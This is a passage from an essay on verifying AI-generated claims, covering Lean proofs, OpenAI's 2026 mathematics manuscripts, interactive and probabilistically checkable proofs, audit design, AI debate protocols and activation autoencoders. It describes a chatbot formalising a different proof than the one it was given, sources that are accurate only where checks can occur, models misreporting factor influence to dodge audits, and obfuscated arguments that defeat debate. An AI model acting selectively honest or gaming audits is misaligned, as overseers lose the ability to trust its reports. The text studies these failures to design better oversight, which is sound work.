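A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The user states a theorem in this language and supplies a proof, usually with help from other programs that search for missing steps. The assistant expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

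The search programs can therefore be full of bugs, and the author can be careless, dishonest or an AI system, because the kernel should reject a bad step from any of them. The kernel of one proof assistant, HOL Light, is only about 500 lines long, so a specialist can read all of it. Twelve referees spent years on Thomas Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify the computer calculations. Hales and his collaborators then used HOL Light in a formal proof, which they finished in 2014.

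An observer who runs a proof assistant still relies on a source. But she no longer has to judge whether each proof's author is competent and honest, and she can use the same kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, for thousands of proofs by different authors. The kernel might have a bug or the processor might make an error, but she can guard against both by running a second checker on another machine. She also has to make sure that the author hasn't added an axiom that assumes the hard part, or used the keyword "sorry", which the proof assistant Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

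A greater risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its readers think it means. A kernel cannot catch this mistake, because it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 published theorems that were translated into Lean by hand, reviewed, and then checked for mistakes by AI systems. The systems found errors in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption and was false as stated. These errors were fixed before release. The paper also reports that a public repository of 3,604 formal statements had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026, about one for every seven statements.

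The proof in words may be wrong even when the formal statement is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example that a reader can check by hand. They gave a chatbot a false proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. The chatbot instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted.

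They found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, and published a paper with a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five, and the same gap recurs elsewhere in the code. Another bound has a different form and proof in the Lean code than in the paper.

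Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code does not show that the paper is correct, but they make no claim about whether it is. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

They also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do. But that result is about translating every possible text, so a mathematician can still compare one lemma with its translation, as they did.

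A valid formal proof doesn't guarantee that anyone understands why the theorem is true. Gonthier's proof removed the doubt about whether four colours are enough for any map, but it still works through hundreds of cases and gives no single reason that covers all maps at once.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results by a model it had not released. The repository holds 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. It also says that many of the proofs come with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without them could contain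 errors.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. A reader can run Lean on the 156 proofs and then ask whether each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. For the other 216, a reader who is not an expert in the field has OpenAI's word and an explanation she cannot check.

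According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes changes that ranged from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation.

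Accounts differ on who found the wrong sign. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. The answer affects how much to trust OpenAI's word, because a source that catches its own mistakes deserves more trust than one that waits for others to find them.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this figure includes only problems noticed within days, and expert review is much slower. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were notable, only one of which had a Lean proof. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), another mathematician said the paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible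 that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the ones that lack Lean proofs.

For some results, the observer can at least trust an independent expert instead of OpenAI. Two of the manuscripts concern the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. One claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and the other presents a proof of a weaker version with 11/12. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, by kwnorton, recounts that in late October the mathematician Alexander Dunn said he believed the weaker version was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. Dunn has a stake in the work because his earlier techniques contributed to it, but he can follow the argument. A reader who accepts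 the result on his word benefits from a published proof that she cannot read.

OpenAI's conclusions may be more reliable than its explanations. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an automated checking tool, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. People who trusted the proofs as well as the conclusions therefore accepted something false. The preprints were case studies rather than a random sample, and even a random sample of 11 sound conclusions would be compatible with an error rate of up to 24% at 95% confidence.

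An explanation can also be useful to readers who don't yet trust it. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 families for reusable lemmas and constructions but did not certify the proofs. A bare list of theorems would not have contained any. Someone still has to check these ideas before relying on them, but a single idea from a long proof may be much easier to check than the whole proof.

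With its next major announcement, OpenAI at first gave outsiders only an assertion. On 26 October it said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics. Proving this is part of another prize problem. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private while they checked whether it was correct. They later released the Lean code and, after criticism, the manuscript.

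Outsiders could then examine the theorem's statement. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model proved a weak form of existence that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, OpenAI's description of the Lean proof may be misleading even if the proof is valid. He notes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments of this part mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in words. The kernel cannot check this, so it was a sensible use of the physicists' time. But such agreement doesn't settle whether the claims answer the prize question.

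### What a clean record is worth

The most direct evidence that a source is reliable is a record of claims that people have checked. Suppose they have checked 300 of its claims and found no errors. If each claim independently has probability p of being wrong, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% at p = 1% and lower for any higher p. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the source's error rate is below about 1%. When no errors are found, dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

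| Claims checked | Upper limit on the error rate if none was wrong | Upper limit if one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how people use the claims. A proof that builds on 50 results, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, has about a 40% chance of relying on at least one false result. OpenAI's sign error spread to two other manuscripts this way.

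These limits apply to claims that nobody can check only if those claims resemble the checked ones, and often they don't, because claims that people can check tend to be easier. Short proofs are quicker to referee, and a Lean proof is easier to write in a field whose basic definitions are already in Lean's library. A source might get one in 1,000 short proofs wrong and one in five 500-page proofs. It would probably make no errors in 300 short proofs, and the observer would learn almost nothing from them about its reliability on the long ones.

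The way cases enter the record can also make it useless. If the formal statements are right, OpenAI's roughly 156 results with Lean proofs include no false ones, however many of its other results are wrong, because a false result would have no Lean proof. To estimate the error rate of the other results, an observer would need to know how many results OpenAI tried to formalise and how often the attempt exposed a mistake. OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtains them, and Free Press Journal reports that earlier versions of corrected manuscripts will stay public, so outsiders may eventually be able to estimate that rate.

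The number of failed attempts matters for a similar reason. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Suppose, for illustration, that a model tries 4,000 problems, solves 300 and produces a convincing but false proof for 5% of the other 3,700. Then 185 of its 485 publishable-looking proofs, or 38%, are false. If the 5% rate falls to 1%, the share of false proofs drops to 11%. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how much selection took place.

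A source can also be reliable about one kind of claim and careless about another. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems from a well-known list. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the mathematician who runs the list explained that "open" there only meant that he knew of no solution, and that the model had found existing papers. The mistake was in how people at OpenAI described the work, and Lean proofs, however many, would not have measured how reliably they describe results.

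The problem is worst when the source knows which of its claims people can check, because it can be careful about those and say whatever suits it about the rest. Suppose that 60% of the sources an observer might face are always right, 35% are wrong 5% of the time on everything, and 5% are always right where people can check and wrong half the time where they cannot. A run of 300 clean checks almost rules out the careless sources, but the selective ones pass as easily as the honest ones, so the selective share rises from 5% to nearly 8%. A claim the observer cannot check then has about a 4% chance of being false, and another 3,000 clean checks of the same kind would not lower it.

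To do better, somebody has to check claims that the source expected nobody to check. This may take a laboratory, a government or a team with years to spend on a formal proof. But few checks are needed, because a selective source would pass ten of them only about once in a thousand tries. Among sources that passed all ten, the share that are selective would be less than 0.01%, down from nearly 8%, provided the sources could not tell in advance which claims the checkers would choose.

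## The case that small checks can reach an argument too large to survey

Unexpected checks can also work on a single long argument. An observer who cannot check all of it can pick a few places at random and check those herself. If the sender could not predict which places she would pick, finding no errors there may be strong evidence for the whole argument.

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how much small checks can establish. For some arguments, a handful of checks is enough, however long the argument is. These methods can verify the justification for a conclusion, but not an account of the process that produced it.

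### A weak verifier who chooses the questions

Suppose two pens look identical to a colour-blind woman, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him and asks whether she did. He can always tell if the pens differ in colour, but if they are the same he can only guess, and he will be right half the time. If he answers correctly ten times in a row, either the pens differ or he has made ten lucky guesses, which would happen with a probability of 1 in 1,024.

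Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim, and the verifier chooses the questions. The prover may be far more capable than she is, and may be lying. The procedure is complete if she usually accepts a true claim from a prover who follows the rules, and sound if she rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does.

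The woman with the pens gets no explanation and never learns which pen is red. Her evidence is that her friend answered questions he could not have predicted. A film of the ten rounds would not convince anyone else, because the two could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that interactive proofs can check any claim a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it had to run. That includes the result of perfect play in many board games whose rules limit the number of moves. A verifier can therefore check claims about games that she could never search. But Shamir's theorem concerns how the work grows as the boards get larger, so it does not provide a way to verify the result of checkers by hand in ten minutes. The prover might also need far more computing than the original search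 took.

### A timetable and a matrix product

The observer needs fewer checks when more of the possible checks would catch a flaw. Zhang and colleagues discuss two examples near opposite extremes.

Suppose a language model proposes a conference timetable and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer turns this claim into a list of requirements, such as that Lee's keynote must not overlap with Lee's panel. She then picks requirements at random and checks each against the speakers' and rooms' records. She has to write the list before the conversation starts so that nothing the model says can change what she checks.

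Suppose a timetable must meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them. An observer who checks one requirement at random has a 95% chance of missing the conflict. She needs 59 independent draws to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%, whereas checking all 20 requirements once would be certain to find it. Even if she avoids repeats, she still has a 5% chance of missing it after checking 19 requirements.

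The second example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. A sender claims that two square tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, multiply to give a third, C. The verifier picks a random column t of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times t. If C is the product of A and B, the two columns always agree.

Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The sender claims that the product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last entry should be 50. There are four possible columns t, and two of them expose the error:

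| t | B times t | A times that | C times t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

The test misses an error at most half the time, however large the matrices. Suppose C has a wrong entry in some column, and the verifier has already chosen every digit of t except the one that multiplies that column. Changing this last digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results by the size of the error, so the results can match for at most one of the two choices. The probability that five independent rounds all miss the error is at most 1/32, or about 3%.

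For 20 × 20 matrices, five rounds take 11,700 multiplications and additions, compared with 15,600 for computing the full product. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, five rounds take about 30 million, compared with about 2 billion. The verifier learns that C is correct but learns nothing about how the sender calculated it.

A conflict in the timetable shows up in one of 20 possible checks, whereas a wrong entry in a matrix shows up in at least half. If the timetable had broken ten of its requirements, five random checks would have been enough there too. Sampling saves work when a flaw shows up in many of the possible checks, but if it shows up in only one, the observer may as well check everything.

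### Spreading a flaw on purpose

A sender can rewrite an argument so that a flaw anywhere in it shows up almost everywhere. Suppose each of the 20 requirements gets the digit 0 if it holds and 1 if it fails. The sender uses the digits v₁ to v₂₀ as the coefficients of a polynomial,

v₁ + v₂x + v₃x² + … + v₂₀x¹⁹,

and writes out a table of its values for x from 0 to 10,006, keeping only the remainder after division by the prime number 10,007. If the timetable has no conflicts, every entry in the table is zero. If it has even one, the polynomial isn't zero, and a non-zero polynomial of this degree can equal zero at no more than 19 points. At least 9,988 of the 10,007 entries then differ from zero, so a single random look at the table reveals the problem more than 99.8% of the time.

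A dishonest sender could fill the table with zeros. Most of the difficulty lies in designing further random checks that tie the table to the timetable, so that the sender cannot make the table up.

In 1992, Arora, Safra, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy proved the PCP theorem (short for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which shows that such checks exist for every formal proof. A sender can rewrite any formal proof so that a verifier has to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, no matter how long the proof is. She always accepts a correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time. Repeating the check five times leaves at most about a 3% chance of error, as with Freivalds' test.

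The observer with the pencil could read the explanation about checkers but not check it. If a proof were rewritten in this way, she could check that checkers is a draw, but she could not read the proof and would understand the game no better than before.

The theorem applies only if the sender rewrites the argument in a longer form. He must also fix the new text before the verifier chooses where to look, or he could invent each bit as she asks for it. The most important condition in practice is that the argument must be formal, because the polynomial is built from digits. Few arguments outside mathematics and computing meet this condition, and many depend on judgements about whether a source is reliable or a method suitable.

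In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi extend interactive proofs with a single prover to arguments that call on human judgement or an outside database. Their methods work if the conclusion stays the same even when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong, or if the judgements follow a polynomial of low degree. The first condition is much more plausible for human judgement. It also fits the lesson of the two examples, because a false conclusion then requires many false judgements, and a random check has a fair chance of finding one.

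### A verifier who makes mistakes

The verifier in a classical interactive proof is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. A human verifier will sometimes misread a record, and an honest language model will sometimes give a bad answer to a fair question. The protocol Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026 allows for both kinds of error. The model states its claim and argument. The claim then stays fixed while the human verifier asks for one detail at a time and keeps a running score, which starts at 1.

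1. Before each round she settles on a number q̄, an upper limit on the probability that a false claim would pass the coming check.
2. If the check passes, she multiplies her score by 1/q̄.
3. If the check fails, she rejects the claim at once.
4. When her score reaches 1/δ, she accepts the claim. Here δ is the rate of false acceptance that she is willing to tolerate.
5. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects the claim.

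If q is the limit for a check that she carries out perfectly, and c is the probability that she carries it out correctly, then the limit allowing for her mistakes is q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q). With δ at 5%, she needs a score of at least 20 to accept. If she makes no mistakes, each passed Freivalds test doubles her score, so it is 16 after four tests and 32 after the fifth, when she accepts. Each passed check of the timetable multiplies her score by only about 1.05, so she needs 59 passed checks.

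Their first theorem is that she accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and a failed check sets it to zero. If the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most q̄, so the expected score never rises above 1. A score that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

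The second theorem concerns true claims. In each round the model must answer adequately, which an honest model does with probability at least a, and the verifier must check the answer correctly, which she does with probability at least c. Over K rounds she therefore accepts a true claim with probability at least (a × c)ᴷ. Zhang and colleagues call a review certified if this bound is at least 1 − γ and the probability of accepting a false claim is at most δ. Here γ is the highest rate at which she is willing to reject true claims. Each extra round makes her less likely to accept a false claim but gives her another chance to reject a true one.

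The table shows how much worse a verifier does because of this when she carries out 99% of her checks correctly and the model always answers adequately.

| Review | Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
| Timetable, random draws | 59 | 5.0% | 55% |
| Timetable, every requirement once | 20 | 1% | 82% |

A verifier who relies on random draws may thus be right 99% of the time and still reject almost half of all good timetables. Going through the list once is better in both respects.

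The 55% figure is a worst case, and it is so low largely because a single failed check ends the review. An organizer who thought she had found a clash would surely look again. If her mistakes on the second look were independent of those on the first, a good timetable would pass all 59 rounds more than 99% of the time, and a real conflict would get past her only slightly more often. But the mistakes may not be independent, since someone who misunderstands a record once may well misunderstand it again.

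Zhang and colleagues also compare five rounds of Freivalds' test on 20 × 20 matrices with one full multiplication, given the same total effort. With δ at 5% and γ at 10%, the five rounds qualify and the full multiplication narrowly misses, because its upper bound on false acceptance is 6.2%. This result is weak because they assumed the figures for how taxing each task is, and halving the figure for full multiplication reverses the verdict. The 6.2% is also calculated as if every slip led the verifier to accept a wrong product, but a verifier who slips while multiplying will almost always get a matrix that doesn't match the claimed one, and will reject it.

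The verifier can choose some questions on suspicion as well as draw others at random, but questions without a known chance of exposing an error don't count under the protocol. Zhang and colleagues calculate the effect for a timetable with ten sessions and 100 requirements, and a verifier who gets 90% of checks right. She needs 332 passed checks if all of them are drawn at random, and 1,663 if only a fifth are. The questions she chooses probably find more conflicts than this calculation allows for, but nobody can say in advance how many.

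Users of these theorems have to supply q, a and c themselves. The structure of the task often gives q, but a and c have to hold even when a model presents accurate answers in a confusing way. Nobody has yet measured them for people who review the work of language models.

### Two models in conversation

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model, the prover, defended an answer and a second, usually weaker, model questioned it. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and 513 from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the questioner accepted correct and wrong first answers that the prover never revised. Dividing the acceptance rate for correct answers by the rate for wrong ones gives the likelihood ratio of an acceptance.

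| Questions | Prover, verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 38% | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

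Some of these ratios rest on very few cases. The 12 comes from two acceptances among 45 wrong answers, and the 1.5 from three among eight. The contrast between the two Sonnet and Haiku rows is more informative. Haiku's acceptance was decent evidence on the easier questions but no evidence on the harder ones, perhaps because Haiku could no longer tell which step to challenge.

In two further runs, Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, and 9% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because those mistakes cluster on questions that are hard for both models.

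Haiku asked questions and formed impressions, much as a person would in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, and those impressions ranged from useful to worthless. None of this tests the theorems, because Haiku kept no score and ran no checks with a known chance of catching an error.

### What the sender does about the audit

An auditor who can make only a few checks may prefer to check whatever the sender calls important instead of choosing at random. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that this gives the sender a reason to call nothing important.

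One modest kind of process account is a model's report of which parts of its input affected its answer. For example, a model chooses between two job candidates and rates the influence of each factor, such as race or punctuality, from 0 to 1. An auditor tests a rating by altering that factor a few times and counting how often the answer changes. For each factor she tests, the model receives a penalty equal to the square of the gap between its rating and the measured influence. If her choice of factors does not depend on the report, the model does best by reporting every influence truthfully.

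Now suppose she tests factors in proportion to their reported importance. If a factor changes the answer half the time and she alters it three times, she will measure 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but never 0.5. An honest rating of 0.5 therefore loses about 0.083 on average whenever she tests it. A model that rates everything at zero is never tested and loses nothing. A nightclub bouncer audited this way would never admit that skin colour mattered, because she would test for it only if he did.

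A bonus for each reported factor that she tests has the opposite effect and leads the model to report influence from factors that had none. Reserving part of the budget for factors chosen without regard to the report does help. In simulations, an agent that calculated its best response reported only 63% of factors truthfully when audits were based on its report, and about 98% when 10% of the audits were chosen without regard to it.

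The required share is not always 10%. If every factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor makes three alterations, she must reserve more than 25% of her budget for honesty to pay better than reporting all zeros. With 30 alterations, a little over 3% is enough, because honest reports then lose less to chance.

Five commercial language models nearly always picked the highest-scoring report when researchers showed them the score each report would receive. They responded much more weakly to the incentive when they saw only a description of the audit rule. A badly designed audit may therefore do little harm with models that don't work out the incentive, though training that rewarded the score would still push them towards the highest-scoring report.

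The sender's incentive to lie also depends on the stakes. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak consider a sender who gains V if a bad proposal gets through and loses L if an audit exposes the lie. If lies and honest reports take the same effort to write, lying no longer benefits the sender once the chance of detection reaches V/(V + L). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, the auditor has to catch a third of all lies.

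Bańka and Chudziak tried this with two copies of GPT-4.1, one acting as a trader and the other as a risk manager. The trader attached four short claims to each proposal, for instance that the risk was within the limit, and the manager audited 30% of proposals. At most 1.2% of approved proposals were bad, whether an audit covered all four claims or just one. They conclude that the threat of a random check keeps the trader honest throughout the report.

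Their own formula suggests that the audits were too infrequent to deter false claims. Auditing one claim in four on 30% of proposals catches a single false claim 7.5% of the time, but deterrence requires catching it a third of the time. Bad approvals also stayed under 1% when there were no audits. Most likely the trader usually reported its breaches honestly, and the manager rejected those proposals. The formula is sound, but it needs to be tested on a sender that is trying to cheat.

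### A flaw that neither side can find

In debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, an opponent looks for a flaw that random checks would probably miss. One AI system, Alice, splits her claim into parts. Another, Bob, picks the part he thinks is false, and Alice splits that part. They repeat this until the disputed part is small enough for a human judge to settle. An argument about a large change to a computer program might come down to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up. If each claim has ten parts and there are six rounds, the full argument ends in a million small claims, and the judge checks one of them.

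The method breaks down if Bob cannot find the bad part. Beth Barnes described this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020, and one of her examples concerns prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 8051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. Bob finds 83 and challenges the third part. But if the number has hundreds of digits and is the product of two large random primes, nobody knows how to factor it in a reasonable time, so Bob cannot tell which part to challenge.

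The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that such a number is composite without producing a factor. Alice and Bob therefore both know that one of her parts is false, but neither knows which. Bob has to guess, and the judge will almost certainly end up checking a small range of numbers that really does contain no factor. Here Bob could show the judge the Miller–Rabin test instead, but in most arguments he would have no such shortcut and would know only that the conclusion is wrong.

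*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes one way to judge an argument too large to survey. In its protocols, an honest debater with realistic computing power can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. However, the debaters have to write out in full an argument that a human could judge, even though the judge looks at only a little of it. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece works.

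### Putting odds on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol from 2025 that keeps the splitting but gives Bob an easier job than finding the flaw. After Alice splits her claim, Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice picks a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat this on that part. At the end, a human judge settles the last small claim. Alice's reward is larger the further Bob's estimate was from the truth, but only if she named the right direction.

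Suppose Alice splits the range of possible factors into ten parts. Bob is sure that exactly one part of her claim is false but has no idea which. He can consistently say that her whole claim is certainly false and that each part is 90% likely to be true. Alice can exploit these estimates only if she knows which part contains the factor. If she picks at random, she will probably land on one of the nine true parts, where Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he is off by about one point. Bob lost the older form of debate because he could not find the flaw, but here Alice gains almost nothing because she can't find it either.

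Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, with computing power comparable to hers, who holds her gains from dishonesty close to zero on average. His computing power stays comparable only if Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time, because the limit on his work contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob using the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

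Bob can misuse his new freedom to express doubt. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on 100 parts, all of which must hold. Bob can call the claim false and give each part a 99% chance of being true. Alice knows he is wrong, but whichever part she picks, his estimate is off by only one percentage point. Her sound argument now looks just like an obfuscated one, and the protocol rejects both.

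An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose an error is put in one randomly chosen part of the argument with 100 essential parts. Each part then has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100.

Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn it, a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong. If these are chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is only 4.

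Only completeness depends on stability. A false claim still loses on average when the argument for it is unstable, but so may a true one. An observer can therefore read something into an acceptance and much less into a rejection, which may mean only that Alice found no sturdier argument. (The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the present authors found the error and repaired it for the 2026 version.)

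*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with something closer to a spot check. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses, or picks one part to pursue. If Alice says that two-thirds of published papers support her and in truth no more than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she cites do not support her. If Bob checks eleven of them at random, he has less than a 5% chance of missing the lie. But if she cites 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper is enough to overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can instead object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

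This protocol protects the judge on each individual question, whereas the earlier one did so only on average. Over d levels of splitting, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and ρ at 4, this is at least 1 in 64, so 191 debates bring the chance of missing the false claim below 5%. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements. Neither Bob nor the judge has to understand the whole argument, but under all these guarantees, the judge's final verdicts are correct by definition.

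Stability seems to matter beyond one particular design. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that uses human judgement only as a source of yes-or-no answers needs at least roughly ρᵈ questions to find the flaw. For a mathematical proof of T steps, each essential, ρᵈ is about T, so debate saves nothing over reading the whole proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate the rest. This does not cover arguments that need every step to hold and that nobody can formalize, such as a long chain of inferences about what somebody intended. Neither the polynomial encoding nor debate lets the observer check only a small part of such an argument.

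## The case that an explanation can be tested by its consequences

An observer who cannot check every step of an explanation may still be able to test what it implies. Anthropic's researchers concluded that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that computes its last digit. If they are right, disabling the second path should produce answers of about the right size that end in the wrong digit. Someone able to disable that path could test this on a hundred sums without understanding how either path works.

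An observer can test a process account in three main ways:

- **Prediction:** she tries new inputs and sees whether the model behaves as the account implies.
- **Intervention:** she changes something inside the model and sees whether the output changes as the account implies.
- **Reconstruction:** she tries to rebuild the model's internal state from the account alone.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take an Anthropic experiment as their standard for a good test. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers proposed that the model gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". A false account would have been unlikely to predict that answer, so the result has a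 high likelihood ratio. Although the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate Claude, Claude itself gave the answer.

Each analysis of this kind takes a lot of skilled work. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that automatically generates accounts of a model's internal state and scores each one by how well the state can be reconstructed from it.

### From activation to text and back

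At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how to turn these lists into English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it, less than 500 tokens long.
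- The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a list of numbers that should match the original activation.

The researchers train the two copies together to make the average of

‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

as small as possible, where h is the activation, AV the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. This is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. If an activation had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstruction was (0.8, 0.6), the error would be 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. The score compares this error with that of a system that ignores the description and always guesses the average activation. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.4, the score would be 1 − 0.08/0.4, or 0.8. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

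This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalized the verbaliser for drifting from the style of those summaries. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

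Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. This would suit an observer with little time, because a computer can score the reconstruction without anyone following what the model did.

### What the descriptions led researchers to

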